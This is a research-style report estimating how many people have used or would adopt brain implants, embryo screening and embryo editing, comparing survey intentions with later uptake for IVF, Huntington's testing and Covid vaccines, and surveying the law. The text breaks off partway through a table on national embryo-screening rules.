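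A brain implant also makes its owner dependent on the manufacturer for software updates, whereas the results of nose surgery don't depend on the clinic staying open. Breast implants are a partial exception because they can rupture and need replacing. In 2025, surgeons removed 45,773 from American cosmetic patients and placed or revised 304,234. But any qualified surgeon can replace them, and they hold no private data.

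Cosmetic surgery and brain chips also tend to appeal to different people. Women had 94% of American cosmetic operations in 2024, and about the same share of botulinum toxin treatments. Men were more than three times as likely as women to tell Pew that widespread use of brain chips would be good for society. A company selling brain chips therefore could not count on cosmetic surgery customers to buy them.

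The analogy may understate demand in one respect, because a facelift rarely pays for itself, whereas an implant that improved someone's work could raise their earnings every year. Rivals might then feel they had to get one too. In Immordino and colleagues' experiment, most people who declined a product meant to improve thinking said no pay rise would change their minds, but they had not yet seen a colleague who used it promoted ahead of them.

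## How many people have brain implants or screened embryos

Millions of people use wrinkle injections and weight-loss drugs, but far fewer have used the methods behind the most ambitious enhancement proposals. Roughly 200 people have lived with an implanted brain-computer interface, nearly all of them paralysed or unable to speak. Several companies will rank a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence, but they do not publish how many families have paid for this. Only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos.

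### Neuralink

Surgeons in Phoenix, Arizona, first put Neuralink's implant into a person on 28 January 2024. A 2016 accident had paralyzed the patient, Noland Arbaugh, below the neck. Later totals come from Neuralink's own announcements, and nobody else publishes a separate count. The table combines announcements reported in Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025) and by Neurotech Reports (2025), Reuters and Silverman.

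| Date | Neuralink's total | New participants per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 | |
| January 2025 | 3 | 0.2 |
| June 2025 | 7 | 0.7 |
| September 2025 | 12 | About 2 |
| January 2026 | 21 | About 2 |
| November 2026 | "30+" | At least 0.9 |

Over the 34 months, Neuralink added a little under one participant a month. The slowdown in 2026 may be smaller than it looks, because the January 2026 figure counts people enrolled in trials, some of whom may still have been waiting for surgery, and "30+" could mean 31 or 39.

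Neuralink has missed its targets. In January 2025 Musk planned 20 to 30 more implants that year, but by late January 2026 the company had added at most 18. At the end of 2025 he wrote that "high-volume production" would begin in 2026. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Neuralink had told investors to expect 20,000 operations a year by 2031, or nearly 1,700 a month. Musk has said the company could consider augmentation once thousands of patients have used the device for years. At two patients a month, its fastest pace so far, Neuralink would need about 40 years to reach 1,000 patients.

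Early trials deliberately admit few people to limit the harm from a device fault, so the slow pace does not mean that patients are unwilling. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that more than 1,000 people with quadriplegia had joined Neuralink's patient registry and fewer than 100 of them qualified for the trial.

Silverman notes that Neuralink did not announce how many people with ALS will take part in LINK, its pivotal trial, or when the trial will end. Neuralink's patient sign-up page, *Clinical Trials*, lists two active trials, one for controlling a computer or robotic arm and one for speech, and a planned trial for people with severely impaired vision. None is open to healthy volunteers.

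### Synchron, Precision Neuroscience and Paradromics

Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, ought to be easier to accept than Neuralink's because surgeons don't have to open the skull. They thread a mesh tube carrying electrodes through the jugular vein into a vein beside the part of the brain that controls movement. Having an operation put off most respondents to the British survey of attitudes to BCIs.

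In June 2026 Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). On 12 November it stopped enrolling patients in its American, Australian and Canadian trial of the second-generation device. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) attributes the pause to a fault in the lead, the wire connecting the electrodes in the vein to the electronics elsewhere in the body. Synchron said it had found no danger to patients and that regulators had not asked for the pause. The company also laid off some staff.

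Ten people received the first-generation Stentrode in two earlier trials, and one has used it for more than five years. Xing and colleagues report that in the four-person trial, scans a year after surgery showed no blocked or clotted veins. That is encouraging, but four people are too few to rule out a complication that affects one patient in 50.

Precision Neuroscience, a New York company, makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that rests on the brain's surface. Surgeons have mostly used it briefly in patients already having brain surgery. When the FDA cleared the film for up to 30 days of use in April 2025, the company had reported 37 such patients. Counting them with Neuralink's participants would be misleading, because a film removed before the patient goes home can't show whether an implant is safe long term or whether people are willing to live with one.

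Paradromics, a Texas company, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone (Paradromics, 2026). The company says its platform is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities", but its current study is a small early trial in patients.

### China

On 13 March 2026, China became the first country to approve an implanted BCI for sale. The device, NEO, is made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, and its electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain. When a person with a spinal cord injury in the neck tries to move a hand, the system detects the attempt and drives a glove that closes the fingers. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai performed the first commercial operation on 13 July.

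By 5 December, 14 people had received NEO commercially, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. That is about three a month, more than triple Neuralink's average but still very few for a product on general sale. The first recipient, a man surnamed Xu, told Yicai that he can now pick things up and pour water, but would like lighter equipment and finer control of his fingers.

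According to the same report, about 120 people in China have lived with an implanted BCI of any kind for more than a month. The figure comes from a talk at an industry conference, and the report does not list the devices or explain which ones count as BCIs. *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reported that in July the Chinese regulator put a flexible implant made by NeuroXess, another Shanghai company, on a fast track for review.

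Public money may help China move faster than the United States. A national venture fund launched in December 2025 can wait up to 20 years for returns, and Beijing has set aside a billion yuan for BCIs and other "future industries". Liu (2026) cautions in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that most Chinese BCI companies are still doing research or early trials, and that hospitals, insurers and patients have not yet settled who will pay.

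### The world total

Independent researchers count fewer people than the companies' announcements might suggest. Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, identified 67 participants in trials between 1998 and 2023. Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, found 80. They counted 57 people across 112 studies, matching participants to avoid counting anyone twice, and added 23 from conference talks, company posts and emails with investigators. Xing and colleagues cite a review that used looser criteria and counted 214.

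The total from Dohle and colleagues rises to a little over 200 after adding the Chinese patients and the people who joined Neuralink's trials after that count ended. This sum is rough because the Chinese count may use a wider definition. The sum also includes people who have died or had their implants removed. BCI Intel, a website that tracks the industry, estimated about 100 for early 2026, but China alone now reports more than that.

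The 57 people in published studies had an average age of 45, and 45 of them were men. Most had a spinal cord injury, ALS or a stroke. Even if brain implants became common among people like them, the small-group route would still need trials in healthy researchers, because no current trial would show whether the device helped someone who could already type and speak.

### Has anyone had an implant for enhancement?

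No company or research team has reported implanting a BCI in a healthy person to improve their thinking. Dohle and colleagues looked only at people with impaired movement or speech, so their work alone cannot rule out such implants. But the companies' trial descriptions also cover only illness and disability, and a successful enhancement would be hard to keep secret.

The closest thing to an exception is Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist who invented one of the early implanted electrodes. In 2014, after regulators had stopped him from implanting more patients, he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own brain. He wanted to record a healthy person's brain activity during speech, to help decode speech for people who could not talk. He woke up unable to talk, recovered over the following weeks and collected some data. Surgeons later removed the electrodes because the wound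 would not close properly. Kennedy was willing to risk his brain, as the small-group route requires, but he did it for research rather than to think better.

Patients can also want more than their abilities back. Arbaugh's operation was therapy, but according to Ashlee Vance's profile in LIFE magazine, he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, even though he knew that the first implant would be the worst one Neuralink ever made.

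### Cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation

Older implants give some idea of how far a successful device can spread. A cochlear implant sits in the inner ear rather than the brain and turns sound into electrical signals that the hearing nerve can carry. Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes deep in the brain, powered by a battery in the chest, to send pulses that can reduce the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant detects the start of a seizure and tries to stop it with a pulse.

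| Device | First US approval | Approximate number worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 1984 | Over a million devices by 2022; some people have two |
| Deep brain stimulation | 1997 | More than 200,000 people |
| NeuroPace's epilepsy implant | 2013 | More than 8,000 people |
| Implanted BCI | None; China approved one in 2026 | About 200 people |

The last three involve brain surgery, so over nearly three decades more than 200,000 patients have accepted electrodes in or on the brain to relieve serious illness.

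Most people who could benefit from these devices do not have one. By the usual estimate, only 5% to 10% of American adults who qualify for a cochlear implant have had one, four decades after the first approval. Allison Willis and colleagues found that about 1.3% of American Medicare patients with Parkinson's disease had deep brain stimulation in the late 2000s. Estimates of how many Parkinson's patients are suitable for it vary with the criteria used. An Italian study judged fewer than 2% suitable under strict criteria, while other specialists suggest 10% or more.

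These gaps do not show how many people refuse implants. Many people with hearing loss never have the test that would show they qualify, and others manage with hearing aids. Some do refuse, because they fear the surgery or belong to a Deaf community that does not regard deafness as something to cure. No national register seems to record how many patients turn down an implant. A reliable figure would help compare what people say about implants with what they do when offered one.

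The low uptake of cochlear implants is a discouraging sign for enhancing the whole public with brain implants. Cochlear implants restore a lost sense, insurers often cover them, and surgeons have fitted them since the 1980s. If nine in ten eligible adults still go without them, healthy people, who have less to gain, are unlikely to adopt brain implants more readily.

### What patients would accept

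People who might need a BCI are far keener to get one than healthy people. In *Perception of Brain-Computer Interface Implantation Surgery for Motor, Sensory, and Autonomic Restoration*, Lin, Tran and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 Americans who had had a spinal cord injury or a stroke at least six months earlier. The researchers described an implant that rests on the brain's surface, explained the surgery, and asked participants how likely they would be to get the implant if it restored a particular ability.

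| Ability restored | Very or moderately likely to have surgery |
|---|---|
| Basic grasp and release | 70% |
| Grasp, fine finger control and arm control | 82% |
| Standing | 79% |
| Walking at various speeds and turning | 92% |
| Feeling in the legs | 73% |
| Control of bladder and bowels | 98% |

Willingness did not differ significantly with the severity of a person's disability or with how much ability the implant would restore. The survey included only 71 people, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Even the most limited option, a hand that opens and closes, appealed to more than two-thirds of respondents.

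When asked about their concerns, 77% of respondents mentioned surgical risks such as infection and bleeding, and 62% mentioned how long the device would last. Healthy people who refuse implants have similar worries, but most of these respondents would go ahead despite them, presumably because they had so much to regain.

The true figures among patients are probably lower. Lin and colleagues recruited through clinics, therapy centres and support groups, which attract people looking for new treatments. They also asked respondents to assume that the implant worked. The researchers worry that companies with unproven products could exploit patients' enthusiasm.

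Healthy people seem to predict patients' views fairly well. Of the British respondents, 78% would consider an implant if they were completely paralysed, which is within the range of the American patients' answers. The same British survey gives no reason to expect healthy people to rush to buy implants.

### Headbands, ultrasound and thought-to-text

Many more people have used worn BCIs. At least several hundred thousand patients in China have used non-invasive BCIs, according to Yicai Global, again citing figures presented at the conference. Much of the research concerns recovery from strokes. The review *Comparative Effectiveness of Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface–Based Interventions for Upper Limb Rehabilitation* covers 72 randomised trials of EEG-based systems, with 2,906 participants in 13 countries. In the most common design, a patient imagines moving a weak arm and the system responds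 by stimulating the arm's muscles.

Healthy people buy similar hardware, mainly to meditate or sleep better. InteraXon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, has claimed hundreds of thousands of users. Flow Neuroscience, a Swedish company, sells a headset that treats depression by passing a weak current through the scalp. It reported more than 55,000 users when the FDA approved the device in December 2025. Both figures come from the sellers, and neither measures how many people bought a headset to think better.

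Sales also overstate current use. The makers do not publish how many customers still wear their headsets after a year, so the closest evidence comes from other gadgets. In a 2016 survey by the research company Gartner, about 30% of people who had owned a fitness tracker or smartwatch had stopped using it, often because they found it boring or not useful. The drop-out rate for headsets could well be higher, because they are more conspicuous than a watch and their benefit is harder to notice than a step count.

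The start-ups with bigger plans have few users so far. Merge Labs launched without a product. Nudge raised $100 million in 2025 for a device that would use ultrasound to alter brain activity. Conduit reported in late 2025 that it had recorded about 10,000 hours of brain activity from thousands of people in its basement to train its thought-to-text models. Those people were evidently willing to wear a helmet for an hour or two, but that is a much smaller commitment than wearing one at work every day.

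### Embryo testing

IVF is already common enough to support a sizeable screening industry. The Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, which represents most American IVF clinics, counted 95,860 babies born after IVF in 2023, about 2.6% of US births. Those births came from more than 430,000 treatment cycles. Worldwide, IVF has led to more than 13 million births since 1978.

Genetic testing of embryos has become common in IVF. About one in eight American IVF cycles included it in 2014, and well over a third did by the end of the decade. Nearly all of these tests look for a missing or extra chromosome, or for a single-gene disease that runs in the family, and don't produce polygenic scores. But parents who have paid for one of these tests can often add a polygenic test without another procedure, because a screening company can use the cells or data the clinic has already collected.

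The number who do so is unknown. American statistics record genetic testing of embryos in general but do not single out polygenic scores, and the companies have not published audited sales. Their products also differ:

- **Genomic Prediction**, in New Jersey, tested the embryo that became the first known baby chosen with the help of polygenic scores, a girl born in 2020. It once offered to flag embryos at risk of very low intelligence, but later dropped this.
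- **Orchid** has sequenced embryos' whole genomes since 2023, at a launch price of about $2,500 per embryo. It sells predictions of disease, not of intelligence.
- **Nucleus Genomics** began selling embryo reports in 2025 for about $6,000. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that they cover roughly 2,000 hereditary diseases and traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence.
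- **Herasight**, also launched in 2025, has charged up to $50,000 and includes predicted IQ.

The best outside evidence of demand for intelligence screening is the Guardian's 2024 investigation of Heliospect Genomics, whose staff told a reporter posing as a customer that they had worked with more than a dozen couples. Nucleus and Herasight have since advertised openly, so the number has surely grown. A reasonable guess is that dozens or hundreds of families have used predicted intelligence to help choose an embryo, though nobody outside the companies can check this.

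Even an accurate sales figure for Nucleus reports would be hard to interpret. Some buyers want only the disease predictions, and others may transfer the only embryo that looks healthy and never use the IQ score. It would be more useful to know how many parents passed over an otherwise suitable embryo because of its predicted intelligence, but clinics do not record parents' reasons.

Price probably limits embryo screening more than moral objections do at this stage. In Furrer and colleagues' survey, half of the people interested in screening would pay no more than $1,000, a sixth of Nucleus's launch price. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that the companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life. If he is right, advertising could raise demand among parents who can afford screening, though competitive pressure had only a small effect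 in Meyer and colleagues' experiment.

The advertised gains are also optimistic. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, parents who picked the highest-scoring embryo instead of one at random would expect to gain only half of it, about seven points. Even that gain would require a score that explains about 19% of the variation in IQ, compared with the 12% or so that Benson-Tilsen gives for current scores. Ilic (2026) objects more broadly in *Embryo testing* that clinics can now get more information about an embryo than is medically useful.

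### Edited embryos

He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos in 2018, and a third child was born to another couple in 2019. All the fathers in his experiment had HIV. He used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. The edits did not match the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, and evidence suggested that not all of the twins' cells had been changed in the same way. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

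Mice without a working copy of the gene do better on some memory tests, which led to speculation that the experiment might also have affected the twins' thinking. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and He said at the time that he opposed editing embryos for enhancement.

Several American start-ups now want to try again. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics in New York, where founder Cathy Tie and her team are testing ways to repair disease-causing genes in cells. Preventive, a San Francisco company with about $30 million and support from Sam Altman, also says it is working on preventing disease. Bootstrap Bio has been more open about wanting to eventually offer parents genetic improvements, and has considered running trials in Honduras.

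None of these companies has reported a pregnancy, so the parents who took part in He's experiment are still the only ones known to have accepted heritable gene editing. The consent form they signed described the project as an AIDS vaccine trial.

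## How well early opinion has predicted later use

Few people have had brain implants or edited embryos, so surveys are still the main evidence of future demand. Some older technologies provide a check on such surveys, because pollsters asked about them early on and researchers later counted the users.

### IVF

Many Americans once objected to IVF in much the same terms as they now object to brain chips. *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of a history of IVF with the same title, cites a 1969 poll in which more than half of American adults thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogacy were "against God's will". The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978, and Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults within two weeks. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it, and that 53% said they would use it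 if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one.

The 1969 and 1978 polls on IVF asked different questions, though Weber describes the second as a repeat of the first, which makes the change in opinion look like a clean reversal. Respondents in 1969 were judging whether IVF offended God, while in 1978 Gallup asked people whether they opposed it because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help couples who could not otherwise have a child. Some of the shift must come from the wording, though the birth of a healthy baby surely mattered too.

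In another poll from August 1978, Harris questioned 1,501 women for *Parents* magazine, and 85% said IVF should be an option for couples who could not have children any other way. But 63% wanted it banned as standard medical practice until researchers knew whether it made birth defects more likely. If they could not have children themselves, 57% would rather adopt and 21% would rather have IVF. These figures come from an ethics board's 1979 report to the US health department, then called HEW. Doctors went ahead anyway, and a Virginia hospital delivered the first American IVF baby in December 1981. Most people in Pew's survey also wanted unusually strict testing of brain chips, but the IVF case suggests that public demand for caution may not delay a technology that patients badly want.

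Opposition to IVF then kept shrinking. In a 2013 Pew poll cited by the news site The Conversation, 12% of Americans called using IVF morally wrong. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* put the figure at 10% in May 2024, with 82% calling IVF morally acceptable. Australian polls give better evidence of a trend because one team ran them for 20 years. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support in those polls for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

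IVF accounts for about 2.6% of American births because most couples conceive without it. Most of the 53% who said in 1978 that they would use it never faced infertility, so these figures don't show how often willingness leads to use. IVF does show that moral objections can fade once a technology solves a painful problem and the babies are healthy. A brain chip for healthy adults would not solve such a problem, unless losing work to AI came to feel like one.

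### The test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disease that usually begins in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show with near certainty whether a healthy adult will develop it. When researchers in the 1980s asked 155 people at 50% risk whether they would take such a test even if no treatment existed, 63% said yes.

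Far fewer people took the predictive test for Huntington's disease than had said they would. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, gathered results from all 23 British centres that offer the test. They estimated that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk took it between 1994 and 2014. The centres did about 535 tests a year up to 1998 and 362 a year afterwards, so the keenest people came early and no later rise followed.

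The count of tests is nearly complete, but the number of people at risk is an estimate. Baig and colleagues multiplied the number of patients by 4.2, a ratio from Australian family records, and added people who became eligible during the period. The same method gives an uptake of 15.4% in Victoria, Australia, and 12% to 15% in Northern Ireland.

Dividing 17.4 by 63.2 gives a conversion ratio of 0.28, or 28 people tested for every 100 who would have said yes. The ratio is rough because the two studies cover different people. Some people at risk also never learn that a relative has the disease, and some of the youngest may take the test later.

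People's refusals of genetic tests predicted their later choices much better than their agreement did. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a plan for research on genetic testing for a bone disease, cites evidence that some people who intended to take the Huntington's test did not, and that nobody took it without having intended to. Baig and colleagues list the lack of a treatment that slows the disease, fear of a bad result and its financial consequences among the likely reasons for the low uptake. More people want a test when its result can guide treatment. Craufurd, Binchy and Evans note greater uptake of tests for some hereditary cancers in *Uptake and impact of predictive testing*.

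### Covid-19 vaccines

In Japan, by contrast, far more people had a Covid-19 vaccine than had first intended to. Hori, Takahashi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Priority Settings at the Start of COVID-19 Mass Vaccination*, followed 13,555 adults through an internet panel. In February 2021, the month Japan approved its first Covid-19 vaccine, 38% intended to have it, 51% wanted to wait and see, and 11% refused. A year later 90% of the same people had received at least one dose, including about half of those who had refused. The vaccine was free but not compulsory.

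The 90% figure is too high for the whole country, because nearly half of the respondents dropped out and those who stayed were older. Officially, about 75% of the population, including young children who were not yet eligible, had received a dose. That is 1.96 times the share who had intended to get one.

*Longitudinal assessment of COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports an American survey that followed 843 adults from April 2021 to February 2022. By the end, 96% of those who had wanted the vaccine as soon as possible had received it, compared with 57% of those who had wanted to wait and 28% of those who had said no. *Psychosocial factors affecting COVID-19 vaccine uptake in the UK* (Smith, Sim and colleagues, 2023) and the Polish study *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior* (Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk, 2022) also found that more people were vaccinated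 than had planned to be.

*Changing Attitudes toward the COVID-19 Vaccine among North Carolina Participants* gives an even higher figure for refusers. Of those who had answered "no" around the end of 2020, 53% had received the vaccine by mid-May 2021, compared with 99% of people who had not been hesitant. These figures show that initial intent did correlate with uptake, contrary to the paper's conclusion, though a "no" predicted behavior much less reliably than a "yes".

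Uptake of other vaccines has fallen short of people's stated intentions. *Pre-pandemic mental and physical health as predictors of COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites a small Hong Kong study from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, in which fewer than 10% of those who had committed to vaccination reported having had it two months later. It also cites a study of Americans at high risk from seasonal flu, about half of whom followed through within five months. Each vaccine is a simple injection, so the difference with Covid-19 must lie mostly in the circumstances. Covid-19 was a bigger threat, governments ran huge vaccination campaigns, and people who were waiting could watch millions of others get the vaccine first.

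### Genetically modified food in Europe

European opinion of genetically modified (GM) food has stayed hostile for decades. In a 2010 report on the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, George Gaskell and colleagues found that opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one and that supporters were not a majority in any country. Foods with a GM label are still rare in European shops, and European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize grown mostly in Spain.

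Few shoppers had the choice of buying GM food, so it is hard to tell whether the polls predicted their behaviour. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap purée made from GM tomatoes and clearly labelled as GM. They sold about 1.8 million cans before withdrawing it in 1999, during a public controversy. John Knight and colleagues later set up roadside fruit stalls in six countries, and a sizeable minority of European customers chose the fruit labelled as GM when it was the cheapest. Many Europeans also eat meat from animals raised on imported GM soya, and this meat does not need a label.

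Hostile opinion kept GM food out of Europe mainly because supermarkets and governments responded to what people told pollsters and campaigners, not to what they bought. The same could happen to brain chips, since a company needs permission to sell an implant even if many people want one. Public acceptance also depends on what a product is for. European diabetics have injected insulin made by GM bacteria since the 1980s with little public protest, because insulin keeps them alive, whereas the first GM crops mostly benefited farmers.

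### What psychologists have found about intentions

In hundreds of studies, mostly of everyday matters such as exercise, diet and condom use, psychologists have asked people what they intend to do and later checked whether they did it. They usually measure the link between intentions and behaviour as a correlation, where 0 means intentions don't predict behaviour and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite an average of 0.53 from 422 studies that Sheeran pooled in 2002. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report 0.42 from 465 studies.

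To see what 0.42 means, suppose that 100 of 200 people intend to join a gym and that 100 of the 200 eventually join. About 71 of those who intended to join would do so, along with 29 of the 100 who did not intend to. Intentions are informative, but they would wrongly predict what 58 of the 200 do. Sheeran and Webb attribute most of the gap in real studies to people who intend to act and then do not, because they forget, put it off, or have second thoughts when the moment comes. In one study they cite, people who worried about a psychotherapy appointment often missed it despite a strong intention to go. Second thoughts are likely to be at least as common before brain surgery.

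A correlation does not prove that changing people's intentions changes what they do, so Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 of every 100 untreated people, but was ahead of only about 64 of them in behaviour.

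Even the 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions. Conner and Norman report that behaviour still rose by 0.20 in 15 other experiments that barely changed intentions, so some of the methods must have worked in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they could act. If an argument about AI raised the share of people who want an implant by five points, uptake would probably rise by less than five points.

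Stable intentions predict behaviour much better than unstable ones. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions held steady and 0.27 for people whose intentions wavered. Some experience of a behaviour helps to stabilise intentions about it. Nobody has used a brain chip to think faster, and most people in Pew's survey had heard nothing about the idea, so their answers are probably unstable.

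### Why hypothetical questions inflate answers

People can say yes in a survey without having to follow through, and some say it to please the interviewer. Economists measure how much this inflates answers by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 such studies in 2005 and found that the typical hypothetical amount was about 1.35 times the real one, though in some studies it was many times as high. Several researchers have found that warning people about this tendency before they answer can reduce it.

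Those studies measured sums of money, so the 1.35 figure cannot be applied directly to the share of people who say they want an implant to estimate the share who would get one. The Covid-19 figures also show that people can understate their later use when a question is hypothetical, because they have not yet seen their neighbours use the product safely. For a new medical product, this may matter more than the fact that respondents do not have to pay.

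### When early opinion is a good guide

Early opinion predicts later use best when people already know what using the product involves and little will change before it goes on sale. Someone who gets a flu vaccine every autumn can predict fairly well whether they will get one next autumn. People who have never thought about a product can quickly change their answers in either direction.

Stated willingness tends to exceed later use when the act is frightening or permanent, or when people have to arrange it themselves and can always put it off. The Huntington's test and an implant both have all these features. Stated willingness tends to fall short of later use when a product is free and easy to get, the need is urgent, and cautious people can watch others go first. An implant could eventually offer healthy people only the chance to watch others go first. Even that would come slowly, because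 companies are adding a few patients a month, while health services vaccinated millions of people.

A "no" in a survey can also mean either "not yet" or "never". Hori and colleagues let people say they would wait and see, and half did. Pew reported only whether people would want a brain chip, so the 78% who said no include some who might want one after ten years of good safety data and others who would never have one.

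### What Pew's 20% might become

In a Pew survey, 20% of American adults said they would want a brain chip. If a past case is a guide, multiplying that share by the case's ratio of later use to early stated interest gives an estimate of uptake.

| Case | Said they would | Did | Conversion ratio | Applied to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's test, Britain, 21 years | 63% | 17% | 0.28 | 5.5% |
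| Covid-19 vaccine, Japan, one year | 38% | 75% | 1.96 | 39% |

The range is therefore about 5% to 40% of adults, or very roughly 14 million to 100 million people. The Hong Kong study would give a figure below 2%, but it covered only two months and only people who had said yes.

A single ratio hides the reason the range is so wide. Uptake is the sum of two groups:

uptake = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Eventual use depends on how many people say yes at first, how many of them follow through, and how many of the others change their minds. About 28% of the people who said they would take the Huntington's test did so, and none of the others did. In the American survey on Covid-19 vaccines, 96% of the most eager people got vaccinated, as did 28% of those who had said no. Pew found that 20% of people wanted a chip and 78% did not. If both groups acted at the American vaccination rates, 41% of people would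 eventually get a chip, which is close to the estimate from Japan. More than half of them would be people who had told Pew they did not want one. When few people are willing at the start, uptake depends mostly on how many of the others change their minds, which surveys measure worst.

The starting figure is also uncertain. In Pew's 2016 survey, which worded the question differently, 32% wanted a chip, and applying the same ratios to that figure gives 9% to 63%. A ratio from one product may not apply to another. Neither case involved surgery on a healthy brain, and both ratios depend on people being able to get the product, whereas no company yet sells an implant for enhancement.

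The lower end is much more plausible for an implant like today's. It shares the features that made people hesitate to take the Huntington's test, and it has none of the urgency or public funding that spread Covid-19 vaccines. Laser eye surgery had reached only about 4% of American adults after 23 years. Reaching 40% would probably take a device that needs no operation or a threat that most people feel personally.

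Applying the Huntington's ratio to embryo selection gives a rough estimate of its use. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, 38% of Americans said they would probably choose an embryo for academic success. The ratio reduces that to about 10%, or some 9,000 children a year instead of the 34,000 expected if everyone followed through. The ratio may be too low here because many IVF patients would need no extra procedure, but the survey also assumed that the service was free, and charging for it could reduce use.

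## What the law allows and who is trying to change it

People accept or reject enhancement as voters as well as buyers, so someone who would never have a brain implant can still vote to ban them. Those who want an implant can't buy one until a regulator approves it. The rules vary widely by method and country. An American couple can legally rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but no company has permission to sell a brain implant to a healthy person.

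### Brain implants and headsets

US law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a disease or to affect any function of the body. An implant meant to improve a healthy person's memory would therefore need FDA approval. For the riskiest devices, the FDA weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury.

That test does not exclude enhancement. The FDA has approved breast implants for cosmetic surgery and lasers that reduce people's need for glasses. Brain implants are harder to justify because of the size of the risk. Suppose surgeons gave the same implant to 1,000 paralysed people and 1,000 healthy office workers, and ten people in each group had serious bleeding in the brain. Being able to communicate again could justify that harm for the paralysed group. For the office workers, the company would have to prove a gain that outweighed the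 harm, and no published trial has measured any gain in healthy people.

The company would also need the FDA's permission to run such a trial. The rules for trials are a little more favourable, because the FDA considers the importance of the knowledge to be gained as well as the benefit to participants.

Healthy people might also get an implant off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. If Neuralink's LINK trial led to approval for patients, a surgeon could try to offer the device to a healthy customer, though the company could not advertise that use. The law protects off-label use "for any condition or disease", which may not cover a wish to think faster. The FDA can also attach conditions to an approval, and few hospitals or insurers would welcome the operation.

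Headbands face fewer obstacles than implants. The FDA does not enforce its device rules against low-risk, non-implanted products that make only general wellness claims, and it accepts better mental acuity as such a claim.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers a short list of products with no medical purpose, including skin fillers and equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. Because these products have no medical benefit to weigh against their risks, they must pose either no risk or only a risk consistent with a high level of protection. In 2022 the European Commission put non-medical brain stimulators in the strictest risk class, which also includes heart valves. An implant that only recorded a healthy person's brain activity does not clearly fit any item on the list, so regulators would first have to decide which rules applied.

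### Drugs

American law treats methylphenidate and amphetamine as controlled substances with a high potential for abuse, and modafinil as one with a lower potential. Possessing any of them without a prescription is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence. Doctors may prescribe them off-label, but only for a "legitimate medical purpose", and federal rules do not specify whether improving a healthy person's concentration counts. In 2009 the American Academy of Neurology advised its members that they could ethically either prescribe or refuse to prescribe drugs to enhance healthy adults' thinking.

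Methylphenidate is a controlled drug in Britain, but modafinil is not. A student there can therefore legally possess modafinil without a prescription, although the website that sold it to her probably broke the law.

### Screening embryos for intelligence

British law lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, and predicting intelligence is not among them. Peter Thompson runs the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the country's fertility regulator. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, he explains that polygenic screening (PGT-P) is unlawful even for common diseases. Clinics may test for a serious condition only where there is a particular risk of it, usually because the family carries a known mutation. A clinic that offered polygenic screening could lose its licence and face criminal charges, according to the National Health Service's Genomics Education Programme.

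Gènéthique's *Le NHS England étend la prise en charge du DPI* (2026) reports that the health service in England will extend funding for embryo testing to at-risk couples who already have an unaffected child, but will not fund polygenic tests.

Singapore forbids polygenic screening too. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, compared the rules in ten countries with many IVF patients.

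| Country | IVF cycles in 2019 | Is polygenic screening allowed? |
|---|---|---|
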